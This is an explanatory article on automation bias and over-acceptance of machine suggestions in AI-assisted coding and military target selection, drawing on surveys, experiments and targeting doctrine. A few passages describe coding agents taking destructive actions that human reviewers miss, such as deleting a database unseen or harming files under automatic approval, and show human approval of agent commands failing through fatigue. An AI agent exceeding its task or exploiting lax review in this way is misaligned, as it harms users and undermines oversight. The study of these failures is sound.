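# Over-acceptance of machine suggestions in AI-assisted coding and military targeting

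## What do AI code assistants and targeting systems ask a reviewer to do?

An AI code assistant is a language-model tool that writes code, from a single line to a whole change, for a developer to accept or reject. A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use these systems, among other things, to pick out people and objects to attack. In both settings, the main safeguard is a person who reviews the machine's output before it takes effect.

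Over-acceptance happens when a reviewer accepts wrong suggestions, and researchers can measure it as the share of wrong suggestions accepted. Developers often accept code that they do not fully understand, and many look at it closely only once something breaks. Officers who review machine-recommended targets may or may not do the same, and answering that requires first knowing what each kind of reviewer is supposed to check.

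### A change to a program

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to stop customers from redeeming the same discount code twice. The developer types the request in ordinary language (the prompt), and the tool returns code. If the tool is an assistant inside the code editor, the developer does the rest by hand. According to GitHub, the code-hosting company behind the Copilot tools, this means creating a branch (a separate line of work that leaves the main code untouched), writing a message for each saved step, opening a pull request (a formal proposal to add a change to the main code), getting a review, and repeating the process.

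A developer gives a coding agent a task, the agent works mostly by itself in the background, and the developer steers it by reviewing the pull request. According to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026), the agent has its own cloud environment, where it can check its changes with the project's tests and linter (a program that flags style errors and likely mistakes) before pushing them.

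So the discount fix may have passed every automatic check before a person first reads it. Passing is some evidence that the fix works, but a test covers only the cases its author thought of. If no test has a customer redeem the code in two browser windows at once, a fix that breaks in that case can still pass. This would be a silent failure, an error that produces no signal the reviewer will notice at the time.

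Human review is one of the few remaining chances to catch a code assistant's mistake. *Software Engineering at Google* describes the company's usual process in its code review chapter. The author uploads a change, and the review tool displays it as a diff, a comparison of the old code with the new. Reviewers comment and the author revises until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". The reviewer thereby vouches that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers can understand it. Google cares more about whether engineers can understand the code, because people read code many more times than they write it. An owner of that part of the codebase and an engineer trained in the programming language's style must also approve the change, though in most reviews one person fills all these roles.

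Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* says reviewers should read every changed line, open the surrounding code if they lack context, ask the author to clarify, and make sure the tests rest on valid assumptions.

GitHub asks for the same thoroughness in reviewing pull requests that its agent writes. If a project requires approvals, the developer who asked for the work cannot supply one, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. In other projects, one person can write the prompt, glance at the result and merge it into the main code. GitHub also holds back a project's automated workflows by default until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets, but a project can turn this off. None of these steps tests whether the approver read the change carefully or understood it.

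### A target

Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a farmhouse, and image-recognition software suggests that the truck is a rocket launcher. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes decision support systems (DSS) like this one from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. If a DSS mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it, whereas an autonomous weapon would attack the vehicle unless something intervened. The difference can depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets on its own.

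The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out what should happen between marking the truck and striking it. Staff point sensors at the truck to establish where it is and what it is. Establishing what it is, which the doctrine terms positive identification, can rest on visual recognition, electronic signals or other physical evidence. If there is time, the truck becomes a nominated target, and analysts fill an electronic folder on it with intelligence. The intelligence agencies may then vet the target, an optional step reserved for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may also have a civilian use. Their assessment does not restrict the commander's authority to attack.

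In the next step, validation, staff check that the target serves the commander's objectives and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when troops may use force. Trained personnel estimate the harm that each weapon under consideration would do to civilians and their property. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the legal issues in target recommendations and decisions. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list of targets. The decision to authorise a strike must not rest on casualty estimates alone.

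The targeting process is shorter for targets that may soon move, such as a truck. For this "dynamic" targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour but accept less documentation. They allow much shorter coordination and approval when a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon.

Blanchard and Bruun describe reported uses of AI in nominating and ranking military targets. Software can, for example, mark a person as a potential target because data on that person's daily life correlate with data on other suspects. Blanchard and Bruun also describe possible uses in tracking targets and assessing the damage afterwards, but they regard the use of AI to set a campaign's overall goals as more of an aspiration.

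International humanitarian law requires attackers to take precautions to verify that a target is a military objective. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* examines how that duty applies to machine recommendations. It treats false positives as a risk at every stage where the software helps: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. The software might mislabel the truck, or label it correctly and later confuse it with a similar truck on the same road.

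It is hard to say who "accepts" a target because the checks come in stages. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that selection in military doctrine is a gradual narrowing of a pool of candidates rather than one act of choice. Several people review the same suggestion for different properties, and the commander at the end sees a candidate that others have already passed. A code reviewer has the whole suggestion on the screen, whereas a targeting officer may be working from information that a decision support system has already filtered and ranked, and cannot easily weigh what the filter left out.

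### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of mistake that result. A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation, such as merging the faulty discount fix or striking the mislabelled truck. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a family in the farmhouse because the software marked no civilians there. Over-acceptance covers only commission errors, because an omission error involves no suggestion that could be counted as accepted.

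The effect can be large. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots using it did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In the weak form, the person did not consult evidence that was readily available. In the strong form, the person knew of the evidence and followed the machine anyway. A developer who merges the discount fix without trying it shows the weak form. The strong form would be trying it, seeing the discount code go through twice, and still merging the fix because the assistant is usually right.

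The evidence cited for the weak form is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no software support, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

Their main example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI figure that contradicted their own. The switch improved accuracy in 29 of those cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure made the errors from these wrong switches larger but not more frequent.

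A sceptic can object that an unsure pathologist who defers to a good system is being sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, but still accepts its score over a sound judgement about an applicant with an irregular income. The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system, but weaker for the pathologists. With 38 losses against 29 gains, deferring seems to have done slightly more harm than good, but a bad outcome doesn't by itself make a particular switch irrational.

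Klingbeil and colleagues provided better evidence with a trust game in 2024. Among players who had judged a partner very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice encouraging cooperation that was labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues do not apply the term to cases where the contrary evidence was out of practical reach or where the workload made checking unreasonable. They therefore decline to use it for operators who reportedly spent seconds on each name from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and speak of wrongful use or misuse instead. The wrong target gets approved either way, so a count of over-acceptances does not by itself identify the cause. The cause matters because training an operator to be more sceptical will do little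 if the operator has no time to check.

People also sometimes rely on machines too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative, often after seeing the machine make a mistake. A reviewer should aim for calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants.

An average score is a poor guide to how well a system will work in a particular setting. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask what a system is meant for and whether its training data support its conclusions, because models tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. Software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not find them in Germany or Russia, and the user may get no warning that accuracy has dropped.

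### Right and wrong acceptances

Acceptance without understanding means accepting a suggestion, right or wrong, without being able to say what it does or why the machine made it. A developer who merges a correct discount fix without following its logic falls short of Google's standard and may regret it when the code needs changing, but the shop still works and there is no error yet. Over-acceptance concerns only wrong suggestions. It can happen even to a reviewer who follows every line but misremembers what the shop wanted.

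A reviewer might see 100 suggestions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and accept 88 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | Right suggestions (90) | Wrong suggestions (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 88, correct acceptances | 8, commission errors |
| Rejected | 2, good advice lost | 2, mistakes caught |

The reviewer accepts 96 of the 100 suggestions, an acceptance rate of 96%. Over-acceptance is 80%, because the reviewer accepts 8 of the 10 wrong suggestions. Under-acceptance, the share of right suggestions the reviewer rejects, is 2 out of 90, or about 2%. The catch rate, the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer detects before they take effect, is 20%.

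This reviewer made the correct decision 90 times (88 good acceptances and 2 good rejections), the same number as someone who accepted all 100 suggestions unchecked. By checking, the reviewer caught two wrong suggestions but also rejected two right ones, so the value of checking depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly accepting a suggestion means bombing a farmhouse and wrongly rejecting one means taking another look at a truck, the checking is worthwhile, but the eight wrong suggestions the reviewer accepted are still a disaster.

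The 96% acceptance rate alone is not enough to tell whether the reviewer accepted wrong suggestions. If 96 of 100 suggestions were right, a perfect reviewer would accept exactly 96%. If only 90 were right, a reviewer with the same rate must have accepted at least six wrong ones. A low rate does not rule out over-acceptance either, because a reviewer who tosses a coin accepts about half of all suggestions, including about half of the wrong ones.

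Measuring over-acceptance therefore requires knowing which suggestions were wrong. An experimenter can know this by planting the mistakes. A software company that logs clicks, or a headquarters that counts approved targets, usually has only the acceptance rate until something fails.

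## How often do developers accept code they do not understand?

Many developers say they use code that they do not fully understand, but no one has a reliable estimate of how often. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and respondents may misremember their habits or make them sound better than they are. Companies that sell code assistants also record which suggestions users accept. These records are a better guide to behaviour, but they usually do not show whether the user understood a suggestion or whether it was right.

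### What vibe coders report

Vibe coding means building software by prompting an AI tool and trying out the result while reading little or none of the code. Accepting code without understanding it should therefore be more common here than in other AI-assisted coding. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders. Of these, 54 had no programming training, 54 were novices, and 54 were professionals who wrote, maintained or reviewed code in their jobs or research.

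Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the median answer in each group.

| Statement (shortened) | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust AI code even when I don't fully understand it | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| I run AI code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| I test or review AI code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
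| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I prompt again instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the AI's code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The median professional was neutral about trusting code without fully understanding it and disagreed with running code unchecked. Medians do not show what share of people agreed. Opinions on trust varied, with the middle half of answers in each group spanning two points on the five-point scale.

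The groups did not differ significantly on either of these statements, but the study was only large enough to detect medium-sized differences reliably, so experience may still have a smaller effect.

Professionals and non-developers differed more clearly in what they did when the code failed. Non-developers were more likely to prompt again instead of debugging, and to give up because they could not understand the code. Professionals also reported checking more often. About 45% said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and the only people who said they never check were non-developers.

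Being a professional no longer predicted these habits once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had used the tools and how many hours a week they coded with and without vibe coding. People who did more coding without vibe coding checked more often, and each step up the questionnaire's scale of hours multiplied the odds of a higher checking frequency by 1.15. This may be because coding by hand teaches people to check, or because careful people prefer to code by hand.

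These answers cover hobby projects as well as serious ones. Only a third of the professionals said they used vibe coding for production work, so a neutral answer about trust might refer to a weekend script. Not long before, in a 2025 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, only 12% of developers said they vibe coded and 72% said they did not, according to The Decoder.

The survey cannot measure over-acceptance, because it did not examine any code.

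### What professionals report

Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, asked 131 software professionals in 14 countries how they use language models in their work. Of these, 36% said they copy and paste generated code directly, often for simple or repetitive tasks. About 66% ask for an explanation before using the code, and 83% treat it as a reference and modify it. Another approach, reported by 55%, is to brainstorm with the model and then write the code themselves.

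These percentages add up to far more than 100 because people reported several habits. At least 19% of respondents must both paste code directly and modify it, presumably on different occasions. The 36% is not the share of developers who accept code without understanding it, because a developer can read every line of a short function and then paste it unchanged. A developer who asks for an explanation may still misunderstand the code, since the explanation comes from the same model and may be wrong.

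Santos and colleagues also asked whether respondents would be comfortable using generated code in production systems without human validation. Of the 131 respondents, 34 (26%) said yes, 28 (21%) said only for non-critical tasks, and 69 (53%) said no. The question was about comfort, so the answers do not show that a quarter of professionals deploy unreviewed code. Some who said yes may work at companies that require review, and some who said no may skip it under a deadline.

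Both this survey and the one by Fawzy and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research studies. Neither sample represents software developers as a whole.

### The claim about a majority

Articles about AI and programming often say that most developers use code they do not fully understand. Ries writes in *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a New Kind of Safety Risk* (2026) that a majority of developers "now admit" to this and that the practice is accelerating, but does not name a survey.

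The claim probably comes from Clutch, a company that lists software firms for hire. *Blind Trust in AI* (Hicklen, 2025) reports that Clutch surveyed 800 software professionals in June 2025 and that 59% of developers said they use AI-generated code they do not fully understand. Hicklen is Clutch's content marketing manager, and the article invites readers to look for a software development agency.

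If Clutch had drawn its 800 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, and 59% would still be a majority. But Hicklen does not say how Clutch found the respondents, what exactly it asked them, or how often they used code they did not fully understand. The 59% could include both a developer who did this once with a ten-line script and one who does it every day. The article's title also drops the word "fully" and makes the stronger claim that most developers use code "they don't understand".

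A comparison with other code would also help in interpreting the 59%. Developers routinely use libraries (packages of ready-made code written by other people) without reading them, and many would presumably admit to not fully understanding those either. Ries replies that a developer who uses a library knows where their own understanding ends, whereas a vibe coder does not, because the generated code is mixed into their own project. That is a reasonable argument for treating the two cases differently, but it does not make the 59% easier to interpret.

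The Clutch survey suggests that many developers have used code they did not fully understand. It covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the practice is becoming more common.

### Trust and checking in larger surveys

The newest large survey is Stack Overflow (2026), with 30,903 responses. It asked how much people trust the output of AI tools at work, and 14,304 answered:

| Answer | Share |
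|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express any trust and reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% a year earlier. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. Someone who trusts AI only for low-risk tasks now counts among the 87%, but might well have chosen "distrust" from a simpler list.

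Distrust had been growing before the change. Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow: Stark Increase in Developers' Distrust of AI Tools*, reported that the share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% in 2024 to 46% in 2025. Using the tools may have made some developers more sceptical. One respondent to Santos and colleagues had tried language models on larger problems and never got a satisfactory solution. But the yearly surveys do not follow the same people, so they cannot show how many people changed their minds.

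The respondents are also volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of people who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they already know. This is one reason to expect that developers understand a fair amount of the code they accept. Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

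Developers do not always check AI output, even when they are sceptical of it. Sonar, which sells code review tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers at large organisations and found that 96% did not fully trust AI output, but only 48% said they always verify it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

The 52% of developers in Sonar's survey who do not always check AI-generated code include anyone who checks nine changes out of ten. The headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* therefore exaggerates when it says that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code". In a survey by the software company Cloudsmith, which asked a different question, 67% of developers said they review code before deployment, according to ITPro's *AI-generated code is in vogue*. Even respondents who always check may count different things as a check, from reading each line to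 running the program once.

### How much code developers keep

Observing developers avoids some of these problems. Sabouri and colleagues, in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development* (2025), found that developers kept only 52% of the code assistant's original suggestions. A retention rate counts what is left after developers have had time to edit or delete code, so a suggestion that a developer accepts, tries and deletes a minute later raises only the acceptance rate.

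The 52% is evidence that developers do not accept every suggestion, but it does not show how many wrong suggestions they accept. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and a developer keeps 52. If the 48 rejected suggestions include all 20 wrong ones, over-acceptance is zero. If all 48 were correct and the developer rejected them as a matter of taste, the developer kept all 20 wrong ones, and over-acceptance is 100%.

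Studies of how developers work are consistent with the high rate of discarded code. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who treat suggestions as drafts, alternate between prompting and editing, and often hesitate to trust a suggestion without outside confirmation. For *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development* (2025), Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues interviewed 16 professional developers between March and July 2023 and heard similar accounts of careful manual review. Those 16 were early adopters who had made an effort to learn how language models work, and the tools of 2023 produced much less code at a time than agents do now.

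Reviewers also question AI-generated code after developers submit it, rather than approving it on sight. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI-generated contributions go through more rounds of review than human-written ones. This may be because reviewers are more suspicious of AI code or because the code has more faults.

### What users allow coding agents to do

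Coding agents may also ask developers to approve actions, such as running a command, installing a package or opening a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code. For example, an agent could delete a customer database while writing a correct fix to the discount code, and a reviewer who read every line of the fix would see no sign of the deletion.

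Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Anthropic suggests that manual review can become a habit, but says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even an attentive user would approve most of them.

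Users reject plans, the outlines of what an agent intends to do, much more often than individual prompts. They reject 39% of plans, according to an account of Anthropic's data by the website Hyrax, which infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command, since a safe plan can still differ from what the developer wanted.

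An experiment by Anthropic gets around this problem because the company knew which commands were dangerous. Hyrax reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (13.6%) and let the other 910 through, an over-acceptance rate of about 86%. A program that automatically classifies commands as safe or dangerous blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. The decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

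This is much stronger evidence of over-acceptance than any of the surveys, although it concerns commands rather than code. The 86% figure may not be typical. Testers in a trial may be less careful than developers whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic used the comparison to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic system. But neither point easily explains why the catch rate fell during a session.

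Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows any code the script contains. Because the study covers only reports of trouble, it does not show how common automatic approval is among users who had none.

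Users who turn off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have switched from checking each step in advance to intervening when something looks wrong, which works only if the mistake is visible in time.

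## Why is generated code harder to check than code one wrote?

To check code, a person needs to know what it should do and where it is likely to go wrong. People who write code learn much of this while writing it, but people who review generated code have to work it out from the text. In most experiments, developers who used AI understood the resulting code less well than those who wrote it themselves, though the gap varied and seemed to depend on how they used the tool.

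### What people learn by writing code

Programmers build a mental model of a program, an understanding of what each part does and why. Suppose the developer at the online shop writes the fix for the discount code by hand. They have to decide whether the program should mark the discount as used before or after it takes the payment. If it does so afterwards, the customer could place a second order with the same discount before it is marked, and the developer may notice this while making the choice. A failed first attempt would also show them where the program is fragile.

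A reviewer who receives a generated fix sees only the result of the choices behind it. They must trace what the code does, guess why it works that way, and compare its behavior with what the shop wanted. The code does not show where a different order of steps would have been safer.

Writing code also forces people to understand what they are changing. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programming without AI has a built-in check, because people usually fail to change code they do not understand. With an AI assistant, a change may pass every automatic test before anyone understands it. Reviewers then have to judge for themselves whether they understand the change, and people tend to overestimate how well they can explain how things work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and first studied it with devices such as sewing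 machines and can openers.

Faulty generated code may also give a reviewer few signs that something is wrong. Spinellis argues that reviewers can often catch a human slip because they think differently from the person who made it. A language model produces probable text, so its code tends to look plausible even when it is wrong.

*I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a function that should reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the list, so "cat" and "dog" become "god" and "tac". The faulty version then reverses the letters again, which gives "dog" and "cat". Its comments describe each step correctly, so a reader will see that the last step does not belong only by comparing the steps with the task.

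The participants were 32 students who had completed one introductory programming course. In each of five tasks, they predicted three outputs from a description of a function, then predicted what the generated code would return. They got all three outputs right in 59% of tasks when working from the description, but only 32.5% when working from the code. Half of the functions were faulty, and the students did significantly worse on those.

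In a study by Zi and colleagues, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the output they expected from the description when the code returned something else. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, since they had reminded the students that the code might contain bugs. But some students may have repeated their earlier answer because they could not follow the code. Eighteen said it used Python features they did not know. The code came from Code Llama, a model already dated when the study was published, and the study did not compare it with human-written code. The experiment therefore shows that beginners struggle to read generated code, but not that they would find a textbook's code easier.

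### A search for planted faults

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people find faults more easily in code they wrote themselves. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, converting a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition, and participants learned the condition only after reading the description.

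The researchers tested every solution themselves and had participants fix any failures, so both the handwritten and the generated programs worked. They then planted four faults in each, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. For the third task, they planted five faults in a ready-made solution that the participant had never seen. Participants had not known that they would have to look for faults. They had to find them by reading the code, with the task description beside it.

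| | Own code | Generated code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time per fault | 37.1 s | 60.4 s | 108.5 s |
| Adjusted time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| False alarms, as a share of all markings | 3 of 127 (2.4%) | 4 of 116 (3.4%) | 17 of 134 (12.7%) |

The times are adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, and to reduce the influence of a few very slow searches. Participants needed about 22% less time per fault in their own code than in generated code, but this estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 1% to 38%). The difference between generated and unseen code is larger and more certain, at 52%. People apparently learn a good deal about code by prompting a model and fitting its answer into a program, though less than by writing the code themselves.

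Participants missed a third of the faults in code they had not seen before, and they also raised the most false alarms there. Their worse performance on both measures suggests that they had more trouble telling sound code from faulty code. If they had only been less suspicious of this code, they would have missed more faults but raised fewer false alarms.

Checking the unseen code is most like reviewing output one had no part in producing, such as an agent's pull request that a colleague must approve. Such a reviewer may do even worse than the participants, who had only one method to read and knew it contained faults. People who expect the code to be fine will probably check it less carefully.

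Much of the advantage of handwritten code seems to have come from memory. Participants said they had recognised 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in generated code. When the remembered faults are excluded, they found roughly 76% of the rest in their own code and 72% in generated code. This calculation is rough, and participants might also have found some of the remembered faults by reasoning.

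The researchers had people fix any mistakes that tests exposed in their own code before planting new ones. People may therefore have remembered the correct version, whereas a reviewer of generated code usually has none to remember because the model's mistakes are there from the start. The experiment also cannot show how well people find their own original mistakes. A developer who has misunderstood what the shop wants may read their own code many times without seeing the problem.

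### What participants believed and what they checked

Before the search, 33 participants rated how well they understood the two programs they had produced, on a scale from 1 to 5. Eighteen rated both programs equally, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. The median rating was 5 for both.

Each additional point in these ratings still went with about 20% less time per fault, which suggests that people have some insight into their own understanding. Some of the 18 who saw no difference may also have been right, since the gap was an average and may not have applied to every participant. In interviews after the search, all participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than code they write themselves.

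Oertel and colleagues also used screen recordings to see how participants checked their solutions before handing them in. The table shows how many of the 35 participants did each of the following.

| Check | Own code | Generated code |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the program's main method | 26 | 25 |
| Edited the main method | 13 | 8 |
| Ran the supplied tests | 25 | 27 |
| Reread the task description | 7 | 11 |
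| Prompted the model | 0 | 2 |

The researchers saw no obvious difference overall in how much participants checked their code with and without the model. Participants averaged 14 minutes 31 seconds to program with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, but they did not use the ten minutes they saved for more checking. Running the same tests on generated code leaves more of it unexamined, because nobody has had to think through each line while writing it.

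Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One stopped checking once the tests passed ("tests pass, zap, done") and called this a problem for "my future self". Stopping there was reasonable for the task as participants understood it, since the researchers had asked for a working solution and had not mentioned that anyone would need to understand the code later.

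### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well their work requires them to understand it. Oertel and colleagues take this definition from a review of practitioners' accounts by Tavantzis and colleagues. A developer who inherits a departed colleague's program has cognitive debt even if no AI was involved. With code assistants, developers can also have it for code they submitted a few minutes ago.

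Participants in this experiment saved about ten minutes of programming and then spent only 30 seconds longer searching the generated code for faults, which is less extra time than the word "debt" suggests. But they also missed about 28 of the 140 faults planted in generated code, compared with 16 of the 140 in their own. One missed fault in the invoice calculator could make every customer's bill wrong.

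These figures may not apply to ordinary software work. Each task involved writing a single method, and three participants who saw little or no difference at this size expected a difference in larger programs. The assistant was also a small model, Qwen3-32B, which the researchers ran themselves with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it failed on the first attempt in all ten trials.

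Correcting the model's failures probably taught participants something about the code. A stronger model would need less correction, so its users could end up understanding the code less. But Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might instead write code closer to what developers expect, which would be easier to follow. Eight participants blamed their weaker understanding on generated code that differed from what they would have written.

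### Larger programs and coding agents

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues gave 69 participants, including 14 professional developers, more substantial tasks, such as adding features to a game of Snake. Each participant worked on one task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, for up to 75 minutes each. The median share of the task completed was more than twice as high with AI. Participants then answered questions about the code they had just produced, and the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. Some of the gap may exist because participants usually produced more of the required program with AI, so there was more code to ask them about.

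Coding agents write even more of the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code.

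| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

A student who guessed would pick the right snippet half the time, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. On questions about JavaScript, which held most of the game's logic, the agent users scored 64%, compared with 95% for the chatbot users.

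The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably the skill closest to finding a fault. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people who work with an agent may still learn how the website behaves, even if they do not learn what is in the code. This is more plausible than another of their suggestions, that these questions may have been too easy, because the chatbot users found them harder than any of the other three types. Knowing how the website behaves would help people notice a broken game, but not a fault that leaves the game looking normal.

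In a second task, both groups had to extend their programs with only the chatbot to help. They did about equally well, even though the agent users had started with more accurate programs. In the researchers' statistical model, the better starting code helped the agent users about as much as their weaker understanding held them back. This is some evidence that cognitive debt makes later work harder, but the researchers did not vary understanding directly, so other differences between students could explain part of the result.

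Students can also change a larger program with AI's help while understanding little of it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With GitHub Copilot, the students finished the first part in about half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

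This does not show that Copilot reduced understanding, and with 15 people the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. But everyone did the first task without Copilot, so they already knew the application when they began the second. One might have expected that familiarity, and the extra features they completed, to raise their scores.

### Making mistakes and asking questions

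The experiments so far compare how well people understand a particular program. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn the general knowledge they would need to check such programs. They asked 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without using AI.

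The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and was not significantly faster. It did worse at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had coded for at least seven years. The result goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. Five participants in the fault-finding experiment similarly said that making mistakes while programming helped them know where to look for faults later. If this is right, an assistant that produces working code on the first attempt also takes away some of the practice that helps people notice when code is wrong.

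Within the AI group, quiz scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
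| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The two people with the best average also let the assistant write their code, but then asked about it until they understood it. Two people are far too few to show that this method works, and they may have been unusually keen to learn. Still, people in the same experiment, using the same assistant, ended up knowing very different amounts.

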